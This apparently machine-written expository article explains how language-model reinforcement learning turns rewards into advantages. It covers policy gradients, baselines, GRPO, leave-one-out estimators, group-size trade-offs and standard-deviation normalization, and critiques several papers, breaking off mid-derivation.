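# Group-normalized and rank-based advantage estimation in language-model reinforcement learning

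## How rewards become a training update

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers. The model answers a prompt, and a program or another model scores the answer. An optimizer then changes the first model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each answer's score is a single number called the reward. Advantage estimation converts rewards into advantages, the signed weights that determine whether the optimizer pushes each answer's probability up or down, and how strongly.

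For several years, the standard way to turn rewards into a training update used a second neural network to predict how much reward to expect. Since 2024, an approach that saves compute by dropping this network has spread, especially for reasoning tasks. It samples several responses to the same prompt (a group) and scores each one against the others. Group-normalized estimators subtract the group's average reward and often divide by a measure of spread. Rank-based estimators keep only the order of the rewards. Each variant discards some information about the rewards, and much of the debate over which variant to use is about what information can safely be discarded.

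### The policy gradient

A language model with parameters $\theta$ writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

In reinforcement learning a distribution over actions goes by the name of policy, so the language model is the policy. One can treat each token as an action or the whole response as a single action. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, notes that many implementations take the second view, which is the simpler one when the reward arrives only at the end. Writing $r(x,y)$ for that reward, training tries to maximize the expected reward

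$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the inner expectation is the success rate $p$ on that prompt, and $J$ is the average success rate over the training prompts.

Gradient ascent on $J$ runs into an obvious difficulty. The parameters affect the reward only through which responses the model happens to produce, and nobody can differentiate through a program that checks an answer. The way round this uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, which is the chain rule rearranged. For a single prompt:

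$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own responses, so we can estimate it by sampling a response, computing its reward, and multiplying that reward by the gradient of the response's log-probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the response more likely. This is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. Since the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, the same reward multiplies the gradient for every token.

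### Baselines

The REINFORCE estimate is correct on average but extremely noisy. Suppose a model has one parameter, the log-odds of answering "yes" rather than "no", and currently picks each half the time. "Yes" earns a reward of 11 and "no" earns 10. The gradient of the log-probability is $+\tfrac12$ for "yes" and $-\tfrac12$ for "no", so a single sample yields an estimate of either $5.5$ or $-5$. These average to the true gradient, $0.25$, but each estimate is off by 21 times the size of the true gradient, and half of them have the wrong sign. If we subtract 10.5 from both rewards, a sampled "yes" gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and a sampled "no" gives $(-0.5) \times (-0.5) = 0.25$, so every sample yields the true gradient.

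The number 10.5 here is a baseline. That it does no harm on average is general, and takes one line to show. For any number $b$ that is the same whichever response the model samples,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are, so pushing all responses up by an equal amount cancels out in expectation. The only step that needs care is the first equality, where $b$ comes out of the sum. The baseline may depend on the prompt, on rewards from earlier batches, or on other responses drawn independently for the same prompt. It may not depend on the response whose gradient it multiplies. (The average reward of a whole group does include that response's own reward, so the argument above does not cover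 it as it stands.)

Which baseline is best? Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give the usual answer, the expected reward from the current state, and call it the choice that minimizes variance. That is slightly too strong. Minimizing the variance exactly gives a weighted average, in which each response's reward counts in proportion to the squared length of its gradient vector:

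$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2\big]}.$$

The two baselines are equal if reward and gradient size are uncorrelated. But the expected reward is much easier to estimate, and nearly every method in this literature uses an estimate of it. Subtracting the expected reward from the reward gives the advantage in its original sense, which is how much better this response did than the policy does on average on this prompt.

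### From PPO's value network to a group of samples

The expected reward is unknown, so something has to estimate it. In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm on which many early efforts to train language models from human feedback built, a learned value network does the job. It is another copy of the language model, with an output that predicts, at each token, the reward still to come; training fits it by regression while the policy itself is changing. PPO's other ingredient is a clipped ratio. A common practice, according to Lambert, is to take between one and four gradient steps on each batch of responses, and after the first step the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote them. PPO corrects for this by weighting each token with the ratio of its new probability to its old one, $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) / \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, and maximizes

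$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big).$$

The clip removes a token's gradient only when the policy has already moved that token's probability in the direction of the advantage by more than a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$. All other tokens get an ordinary policy-gradient update.

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek on a model for mathematics, describes two drawbacks of the value network. The network is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory use and computation. It is also hard to train well, because it has to make an accurate prediction at every token, while the reward usually arrives only at the last one.

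Their alternative was to sample $G$ responses to the same prompt and use the average reward as the baseline. This works because a baseline only has to be near the expected reward for the prompt, which the average estimates directly. It does not have to depend on the text so far. The standard error of the average is proportional to $1/\sqrt{G}$. For a prompt that the model solves half the time, it is about 0.18 with 8 responses and 0.06 with 64. The average also comes from the same policy that wrote the responses, so it cannot lag behind training as a baseline fitted by regression can. Lambert points out that this method suits language models unusually well because restarting one from the same prompt is trivial, whereas trying several actions from an identical state is awkward for a robot.

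Using a group average instead of a value network loses detail within a response. A value network can detect that a proof was going well until line six, but a group average is one number for the whole prompt, so every token of a response gets the same advantage. Mishra and colleagues describe this as a failure of credit assignment, since filler words and the decisive step receive equal credit. That is right for a single response, but it doesn't make the expected gradient wrong. By the argument above, a baseline that depends only on the prompt is as unbiased as a finer one. Credit that falls on irrelevant tokens averages out over many samples, though it makes the gradient estimate noisier.

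### GRPO as DeepSeekMath introduced it

Shao and colleagues called their method Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the old policy generates responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$ with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each response's advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\operatorname{sd}(r)},$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\operatorname{sd}(r)$ is their standard deviation.

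The argument for replacing the value network accounts for the numerator. The division by the standard deviation is a further choice, and nothing in that argument requires it. The policy then maximizes, averaged over prompts,

$$\frac1G\,\big(J_1 + \dots + J_G\big), \qquad J_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t} \Big\{ \min\big(\rho_{i,t} \hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big] \Big\}.$$

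The last term is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from a frozen reference model. PPO, as applied to language models, subtracted this penalty from the reward at each token. Shao and colleagues moved it from the reward to the loss, so the advantage depends only on the rewards.

The main training run in DeepSeekMath started from an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters and used about 144,000 mathematics questions. It sampled 64 outputs per question, set the KL coefficient $\beta$ to 0.04, and made a single update after each sampling stage. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

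The original GRPO made only one update per batch. At the first gradient step on a batch, the new and old policies are identical, so every ratio equals 1 and the clip does nothing. The original GRPO was therefore in effect a REINFORCE update with a particular advantage, a per-response average over tokens and a KL penalty. This makes it reasonable to study the advantage by itself. Mishra and colleagues also set the clipping and the penalty aside, on the grounds that these affect only the size of the optimization step. That seems wrong for the KL term, which adds its own gradient towards the reference model. But the term is added separately and doesn't change the advantages. It has also become less common. Lambert reports that many reasoning-focused training codes turn it off entirely, and *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026), for instance, writes out the GRPO objective without it.

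It is unclear how much of the gain came from the advantage itself. On a smaller model, Shao and colleagues compared GRPO with online rejection sampling, which trains on all the correct responses with equal weight and ignores the wrong ones. GRPO did better, and they attributed this to its use of positive and negative weights of varying size. But the two methods also drew their rewards from different sources, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of those weights, let alone the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

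### Verifiable and learned rewards

Language-model training mainly uses two kinds of reward. A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the response, for example by comparing its final answer with the known one or by running its code against tests, and is usually 0 or 1. A learned reward comes from a model, usually trained on human judgements of which of two responses is better, and can be any real number. Lambert uses this difference to distinguish reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses learned rewards.

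GRPO is commonly associated with 0/1 rewards, but the rewards in *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced it, came from a learned reward model. Shao and colleagues list GRPO's reward source as "Model", whereas they list "Rule" for rejection sampling. They present the graded scores as a strength because responses could be reinforced more or less according to the size of their reward. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) replaces GRPO's advantages with ranks. Its footnote describing GRPO as originally meant for mathematics and logic tasks with rewards of 0 or 1 is right about the mathematics but wrong about the rewards. The association with 0/1 rewards fits later practice better, and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) is the best-known example.

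The reward model in *DeepSeekMath* learned from rule-based judgements of whether answers were correct rather than from human preferences, so its continuous scores approximated something checkable. Yet Shao and colleagues justified comparing responses within a group partly with an argument about preference data. They argued that reward models typically train on comparisons between outputs for the same question, so a method that compares rewards within a group should suit them.

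That argument deserves spelling out, because the case for rank-based advantages also starts from it. The standard reward model for human preferences rests on the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response has a score and the probability that a judge prefers response $i$ to response $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over many pairs. This loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change it, and the constant can be different for every prompt. A reward of 4.4 on one prompt and 1.4 on another is therefore weak evidence that the model did better on the first.

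In theory, the reward gap between two responses to the same prompt predicts how often the higher-scoring one wins: 73% of the time for a gap of 1, 95% for a gap of 3, and 99% for a gap of 5. But the training data only weakly constrains these gaps, because a label records which response won, not by how much. A few comparisons may be enough to establish which of two responses people prefer, but distinguishing a 95% preference from a 99% one takes many more. The loss on a correctly ordered pair also keeps falling as the gap widens, so the final gap depends partly on when training stops. Annotators sometimes grade how much better one response is, but Lambert reports that the most common practice is to reduce the grades to a binary choice. Meta's Llama 2 used the size of the preference in its loss, but Llama 3 dropped it after the team saw diminishing improvements.

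So the data support the order of the scores better than the distances between them. Choi and colleagues say that comparisons are often more reliable than score differences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and calls a reward model's ordering trustworthy and its absolute scores arbitrary. The zero point is arbitrary, but the gaps between scores are estimates, though perhaps poor ones. The order can also be wrong, most easily where two scores nearly tie.

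### Two example groups

Two small groups of responses will serve to compare the estimators.

Group A has four responses to one prompt, with learned rewards 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 4.4. Taken at face value under the Bradley–Terry model, these rewards imply that the first three responses are close to interchangeable, since a judge would prefer the third to the first only about 60% of the time. The judge would prefer the fourth to the third about 95% of the time. The fourth response may really be that much better, or it may have some feature that the reward model scores too highly, and a human reader would place it level with the others or below them. We can't tell which from the rewards alone, but an estimator still has to weight the responses.

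Group B has eight responses with verifiable rewards of 0 or 1, and comes in two versions, one with a single correct response and one with four. The observed success rates, 1/8 and 1/2, are rough estimates of the true success rate $p$. A prompt with $p = 1/8$ produces exactly one correct response in about 39% of groups of eight, and a prompt that the model solves only 3% of the time still produces exactly one in about 19%. With only two possible rewards, the order of the rewards and the distances between them carry the same information within the group. Both show only which responses are correct, and all the correct ones tie.

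## Subtracting the group mean, with and without the response itself

GRPO's baseline includes each response's own reward, so the proof that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged does not apply to it. Leaving each response out of its own baseline fixes this, but it only multiplies each mean-subtracted reward by G/(G − 1), where G is the group size.

### The leave-one-out baseline

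Write $s_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ for the gradient of response $i$'s log-probability, and $g$ for the true gradient of the expected reward on the prompt. The leave-one-out estimator, which the language-model literature calls RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), compares each response with the average of the other $G-1$:

$$\hat g_{\text{LOO}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \big(r_i - \bar r_{-i}\big)\, s_i, \qquad \bar r_{-i} = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

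The proof that this is unbiased is short, and *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives it in essentially this form. The term $r_i s_i$ averages to $g$, as in plain REINFORCE. For any other response $j$, the model samples $y_j$ independently of $y_i$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[r_j\, s_i] = \mathbb{E}[r_j]\;\mathbb{E}[s_i] = \mathbb{E}[r_j] \cdot 0 = 0.$$

Every subtracted term has zero expectation, so $\mathbb{E}[\hat g_{\text{LOO}}] = g$. The argument holds for rewards of any size or distribution, but it requires $r_j$ to depend only on $y_j$. It therefore fails when rewards depend on the rest of the group, as they do with pairwise comparisons.

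### Including the response's own reward

The full group mean is a weighted average of the response's own reward and the mean of the others:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{G}\, r_i + \frac{G-1}{G}\, \bar r_{-i} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r_i - \bar r = \frac{G-1}{G}\,\big(r_i - \bar r_{-i}\big).$$

Including the response in its own baseline multiplies every advantage in a group by exactly $(G-1)/G$, so the update keeps its direction. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, call this version biased because its expectation is $(G-1)/G$ times the true gradient. That is correct, but the bias only has the effect of a slightly lower learning rate.

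For the two example groups, the advantages are:

| Group | Mean-centred | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| A: rewards 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 4.4 | −1.0, −0.8, −0.6, 2.4 | −1.33, −1.07, −0.8, 3.2 |
| B: one correct of eight | correct 0.875, wrong −0.125 | correct 1, wrong −0.143 |
| B: four correct of eight | correct 0.5, wrong −0.5 | correct 0.571, wrong −0.571 |

The factor is 4/3 in group A and 8/7 in group B. Neither version changes how the responses in group A compare with each other. The reward of 4.4 raises the mean to 2.0, so both versions give a negative advantage to the response with reward 1.4, although it scored second best.

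The constant matters when the group size varies. It is 1/2 for two responses, 3/4 for four, 7/8 for eight and 63/64 for sixty-four. If a training run samples four responses for some prompts and sixty-four for others, or loses some responses to time-outs, mean-centring gives the small groups less weight than they should have, a problem the leave-one-out version avoids.

The factor $(G-1)/G$ also matters when the loss contains another term that does not shrink with the advantages, such as GRPO's KL penalty. With a fixed coefficient $\beta$, multiplying the reward gradient by $(G-1)/G$ changes its balance with the penalty as much as multiplying $\beta$ by $G/(G-1)$ would. That is an increase in $\beta$ of a third for groups of four but under 2% for groups of sixty-four. If the penalty is part of the reward instead, both shrink together and the balance stays the same.

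If neither complication is present, the constant only rescales the step. Under plain gradient ascent, changing the learning rate can undo it, as Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in a footnote in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*. Adam and similar optimizers undo it automatically because they divide each parameter's step by a running estimate of its gradient's typical size. Almost the only other effect is that a cap on the gradient norm would take effect slightly less often.

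None of this covers GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. The standard deviation also includes the response's own reward, but the effect of including it is not a constant factor.

### From routing problems to language models

The leave-one-out baseline is older than its use in language models. *ARMS* (2021), a paper on gradient estimates for binary variables, traces it to Salimans and Knowles (2014), while *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling Without Replacement* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2020) credits Mnih and Rezende (2016). The usual reference is a workshop paper by Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* They trained a network to propose short tours through 20 cities (the travelling salesman problem), and compared sampling several tours per map with sampling a single tour and computing the baseline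 separately. Sampling several tours reached the same performance with less data. It also took little extra computation, because the part of the network that processes the map had to run only once per map.

Kool and colleagues also sampled without replacement, so that the same tour never comes up twice. This makes the samples dependent, so the proof above no longer applies, and they had to add importance weights to keep the estimator unbiased. Language-model training samples with replacement and doesn't need this correction.

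*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) brought the method to RLHF. It argues that PPO's machinery is meant to control noisy gradient estimates, which are mostly not a problem in fine-tuning. A pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, so its gradient estimates are less noisy than those of a randomly initialized policy. In the paper's PPO runs, the clip affected the loss less than 5% of the time, and removing it did no harm.

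They trained two open models of about 7 billion parameters, Pythia and Llama, on two preference datasets, one of Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and one of assistant dialogues (Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, or HH). For each pairing of model and dataset, all methods that used a reward model shared the same one. GPT-4 then judged how often the trained model's output beat a reference answer:

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
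|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Policy gradient with learned baseline | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

These results did a lot to make methods without a value network respectable, but the size of the gap to PPO is doubtful. The PPO-trained Llama wrote replies of 16.5 tokens on average, against about 60 for RLOO, which suggests that the PPO run went wrong. Ahmadian and colleagues settled on a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for all methods, the lowest value they tried for any of them, so PPO might have done better with a lower one. RLOO with four responses also generated more text per training step than the methods with one response per prompt.

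The table doesn't report the spread across runs. On HH with Pythia, two responses per prompt beat four by 3.9 points, which the theory doesn't predict, so differences of a few points may be noise. RLOO scores above the moving-average baseline and PPO in all three columns, so that ordering is more trustworthy than the size of the margins. But these results come from short replies by 2023 models, scored by a learned reward, and are weak evidence about PPO on long reasoning tasks.

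### The gradient as an average over pairs

In an appendix, Ahmadian and colleagues note that with two responses the leave-one-out update takes a simple form. It raises the log-probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one, both in proportion to the gap between their rewards. The same is true of larger groups, pair by pair. Writing out the leave-one-out baseline gives a sum of terms $(r_i - r_j)\, s_i$ over all ordered pairs, and combining each pair's two terms gives

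$$\hat g_{\text{LOO}} = \binom{G}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<j} \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_i - r_j)(s_i - s_j).$$

An average like this one, of a symmetric function over all pairs in a sample, is called a U-statistic. Hoeffding developed the theory of U-statistics in 1948. Zhou and colleagues recognized that the GRPO gradient is a U-statistic and used the theory to calculate its error. Their main analysis omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the clip and the KL penalty, so "GRPO" in their title mostly refers to the leave-one-out estimator. A supplement extends the results to the standardized version.

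Pairs with equal rewards contribute nothing to the gradient. With one correct response in group B, 7 of the 28 pairs contribute, and with four correct responses, 16 do.

For the error, take as a benchmark an oracle that knows the expected reward $V$ on the prompt and uses it as the baseline. The leave-one-out advantage splits into the oracle's advantage and the error of the estimated baseline:

$$r_i - \bar r_{-i} = (r_i - V) - (\bar r_{-i} - V).$$

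These two parts make uncorrelated contributions to the gradient estimate, so their mean squared errors add. For a single prompt the total, in the exact form that Gong and colleagues give, is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g_{\text{LOO}} - g\|^2 = \frac{c_2}{G} + \frac{c_3}{G(G-1)}, \qquad c_3 = \mathbb{E}\|s\|^2\, \operatorname{Var}(r) + \|g\|^2,$$

where $c_2$ is the error of the oracle's estimate from a single response. The first term is the oracle's error with $G$ responses, and the second is the price of not knowing $V$. The price falls with the square of the group size, so in large groups it becomes negligible.

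If a response's gradient length is unrelated to its reward, and the true gradient is small compared with the noise in a single response, then $c_3 \approx c_2$ and the sum simplifies to about $c_2/(G-1)$, which is the oracle's error with one response fewer. Eight responses with a leave-one-out baseline therefore give about the same squared error as seven with a perfect baseline, or about 14% more than eight with a perfect baseline. With sixty-four responses, the increase is under 2%.

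Measurements by Zhou and colleagues fit this. They computed gradients for Qwen models with 0.5 billion parameters on 500 arithmetic questions, using no baseline, the group baseline and the oracle baseline. Using no baseline gave the largest error at every group size from 4 to 64. The group baseline came close to the oracle at a group size of 8 and was nearly indistinguishable from it at 32 and above.

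This oracle has only one number per prompt, so matching it does not mean that GRPO matches a perfect value network of the kind PPO uses. Zhou and colleagues prove that the group baseline is asymptotically the best among baselines that depend only on the prompt, provided the gradient's squared length is uncorrelated with the reward. An accurate value network could still have lower variance because it makes a separate prediction at every token.

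### How many responses per prompt?

If computing power limits a training step to $N$ responses, more responses per prompt means fewer prompts. With $B$ prompts and $G$ responses each, so that $N = BG$, the squared error of the whole batch's gradient is

$$\frac{c_1}{B} + \frac{c_2}{BG} + \frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)} = \frac{1}{N}\Big(c_1 G + c_2 + \frac{c_3}{G-1}\Big).$$

Here $c_1$ measures how much the true gradient differs from one prompt to another, and $c_2$ and $c_3$ are now averages over prompts. Large groups waste the budget on too few prompts, while small ones have noisy baselines. Setting the derivative with respect to $G$ to zero gives the best size,

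$$G^* = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}.$$

Zhou and colleagues derived nearly the same formula, without the 1, from an upper bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. They call the optimal size universal because the formula does not include the budget or the number of training steps. The best size at a given point in training does not depend on the budget, but it can change during training because $c_1$ and $c_3$ depend on the model's parameters. Gong and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Zhou's, found that the best size varied both across datasets and during training. They propose re-estimating it about every 50 steps from a pilot sample, and report better results than with fixed sizes for modest extra computation.

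How much the wrong group size raises the error depends on the ratio of $c_3$ to $c_1$. If $c_3$ is 961 times $c_1$, and $c_2 \approx c_3$ as before, the best size is 32. Groups of 16 or 64 then raise the squared error by less than 2%, and groups of 8 or 128 by 7–8%. If prompts differ more, so that $c_3$ is only 9 times $c_1$, the best size is 4 and groups of 64 more than quadruple the error. Gong and colleagues find some checkpoints at which the error depends strongly on group size.

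The training experiments do not clearly identify an optimal group size. On GSM8K, Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with 1,024 responses per step, running each of six group sizes five times. A size of 32 had the highest average accuracy at every checkpoint except the earliest, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. On MATH, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model once per setting. The best size was 64 for the two smaller budgets and 128 for the largest, where accuracy for all six sizes was between 76.7% and 77.6%. At the smallest budget, accuracy fell from 76.8% with groups of 4 to 74.9% with groups of 8, then rose to 77.5% with groups of 16, a pattern that the formula cannot produce. A flat optimum and a lot of run-to-run noise would explain these results.

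### Unanimous groups

If all responses in a group get the same reward, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The prompt then contributes no reward gradient, whether the model got everything right or everything wrong. This rarely happens with real-valued learned rewards, since exact ties are uncommon. With 0/1 rewards it happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$:

| Success rate $p$ | $G = 8$ | $G = 16$ | $G = 64$ |
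|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.03 or 0.97 | 78% | 61% | 14% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Most prompts in a batch can therefore contribute nothing to the gradient when the training prompts are much too hard or, later in training, when the model has learned to solve most of them. The gradient remains correct on average, but it is noisy because it comes from few prompts.

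DAPO, a training recipe that Yu and colleagues published in 2025, addresses this with dynamic sampling. It discards groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong, and keeps drawing new prompts until the batch contains the intended number of mixed groups. Each update then uses a full batch of informative groups, but requires generating more responses.

### Is the group-relative advantage biased?

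In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study advantages only in mixed groups, since only those groups produce an update. They conclude that the estimator systematically underestimates advantages on hard prompts and overestimates them on easy ones, and warn that a model may therefore learn too little from hard prompts.

Their calculation compares the group mean with the true success rate $p$. Over all groups the mean is right on average. Given that a group is mixed, its expected value is

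$$\mathbb{E}[\bar r \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{p - p^G}{1 - p^G - (1-p)^G},$$

which is above $p$ when $p < 0.5$ and below it when $p > 0.5$. For a prompt with $p = 0.03$ and eight responses it is about 0.14. In fact a mixed group of eight cannot have a mean below 1/8, so for this prompt the baseline is always too high. In group B with one correct response, the correct one gets an advantage of 0.875, where the true value would be 0.97. Yang and colleagues also show that, for groups of up to eight and success rates spread evenly between 0 and 0.25, a mixed group underestimates the advantage more than 78% of the time.

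All of that is right, but the warning about hard questions does not follow. Let $Z(p) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$ be the probability of a mixed group. Unanimous groups contribute exactly zero, so the unbiased leave-one-out gradient has to come entirely from the mixed ones:

$$g = \mathbb{E}[\hat g_{\text{LOO}}] = Z(p)\,\mathbb{E}[\hat g_{\text{LOO}} \mid \text{mixed}] \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}[\hat g_{\text{LOO}} \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{g}{Z(p)}.$$

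For $p = 0.03$ and $G = 8$, $Z(p)$ is 0.216, so a mixed group's gradient is on average 4.6 times larger than the true one. With the response's own reward in the mean, it is still 4.0 times larger. Each correct response gets a slightly smaller advantage, but on average about 14% of the responses in mixed groups are correct, compared with only 3% of the policy's responses overall, and this surplus far outweighs the reduction. The other 78% of groups contribute nothing, which brings the average over all groups back down to the correct value.

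The true advantage $r_i - p$ is the wrong benchmark for mixed groups alone. It gives an unbiased gradient when applied to all groups, including the unanimous ones, where it is not zero. If applied only to mixed groups, it would also overshoot, by a factor of 4.5 in this example. A mismatch with it on a selected subset of groups is therefore not evidence that the update neglects hard prompts.

Yang and colleagues propose a correction that multiplies each advantage by an exponential factor. On prompts that are harder than a running average of the model's success rate, the factor enlarges the advantages of correct responses and shrinks those of wrong ones. On easier prompts it does the reverse. They report improvements on five mathematics benchmarks when they add the correction to GRPO and its variants. The unweighted gradient needed no correction for difficulty, so these improvements, if real,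 would be evidence for weighting prompts differently.

The weighting also doesn't quite achieve their aim of strengthening hard prompts and restraining easy ones. Suppose a prompt's true success rate and its success rate in the group are both 0.9, and the running average is 0.5. Apart from an overall constant, the rule multiplies the advantages of correct responses by 0.67 and those of wrong ones by 1.49. But the few wrong responses account for nine tenths of the expected gradient, so the prompt's total gradient grows by 41%. It grows by exactly as much for a prompt with a success rate of 0.1 and the same running average.

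### Fresh prompts or another try

DAPO's dynamic sampling trains only on mixed groups. If the factor $1/Z(p)$ inflates the gradient from a mixed group on a hard prompt, does DAPO put too much weight on hard prompts?

Filtering out groups with identical rewards does not give hard prompts extra weight overall, because their groups also pass the filter less often. Suppose a run draws 1,000 groups of eight from prompts with $p = 0.5$ and another 1,000 from prompts with $p = 0.03$. About 992 of the first kind and 216 of the second are mixed. The average leave-one-out gradient of a mixed group is 1.008 times the true gradient for the first kind and 4.6 times for the second, so each kind contributes a total of about 1,000 times its true gradient. In general, a prompt enters the batch with a frequency proportional to $Z(p)$ and then contributes $g/Z(p)$ on average, so the factors of $Z(p)$ cancel.

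Replacing unanimous groups, whose responses all earn the same reward, with groups from fresh prompts reduces the noise of each update without changing the relative weights of prompts. It also multiplies the overall step size by one over the fraction of groups that are mixed. Because this factor is the same for all prompts and changes slowly during training, an adaptive optimizer compensates for most of it. The relative weights stay the same as long as unanimous groups contribute zero, so the result also holds for the z-score advantage.

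Resampling the same prompt until it produces a mixed group does change the weights, because every prompt then enters the batch equally often and nothing offsets the $1/Z(p)$. With groups of eight, a prompt at $p = 0.03$ counts 4.6 times as much as it should and one at $p = 0.01$ almost 13 times, while a prompt at $p = 0.5$ hardly changes. Easy prompts are overweighted in the same way, since $Z(p) = Z(1-p)$. For very hard prompts $Z(p) \approx Gp$, so the expected update is close to $\nabla p / (Gp) = \tfrac{1}{G} \nabla \log p$. The procedure then maximizes the logarithm of the success rate on those prompts instead of the success rate itself. It also requires more sampling in proportion to the weight, because a prompt needs $1/Z(p)$ groups on average to produce a mixed one.

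## Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Subtracting the mean leaves each advantage in the units of the reward. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which turns the advantage into a z-score: how many standard deviations a response's reward is above or below the group's mean. Unlike the leave-one-out factor, the standard deviation varies between groups of the same size, so dividing by it changes how much each group counts relative to the others. For some rewards, it also changes the direction of the average update.

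### Z-scores for 0/1 rewards

Suppose $k$ of $G$ responses are correct and the rewards are 0 or 1. The mean is $k/G$, and the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{k}{G}\Big(1 - \frac{k}{G}\Big)} = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

Dividing the two possible deviations, $1 - k/G$ and $-k/G$, by $\sigma$ gives

$$\hat A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad \hat A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

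In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) give the same formulas and note that rescaling the rewards does not change the advantages. A correct answer worth 10 points gets the same advantage as one worth 1.

For the two example groups:

| Group | Standard deviation | z-scores |
|---|---|---|
| A: rewards 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 4.4 | 1.39 | −0.72, −0.57, −0.43, 1.72 |
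| B: one correct of eight | 0.33 | correct 2.65, wrong −0.38 |
| B: four correct of eight | 0.5 | correct 1, wrong −1 |

Within a group, the z-scores are proportional to the mean-centred advantages, but the scaling factor differs between groups. Dividing by the standard deviation triples the advantages in the group with one correct response and doubles them in the group with four.

### The largest possible advantage

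The only correct response in a group of eight gets $\sqrt 7 \approx 2.65$, and no response in any group of eight can get more, whatever the rewards are. To see why, let $d$ be one response's deviation from the mean. The other $G-1$ deviations must sum to $-d$, and their squares add up to the least when they are all equal, which gives a total of $d^2/(G-1)$. So

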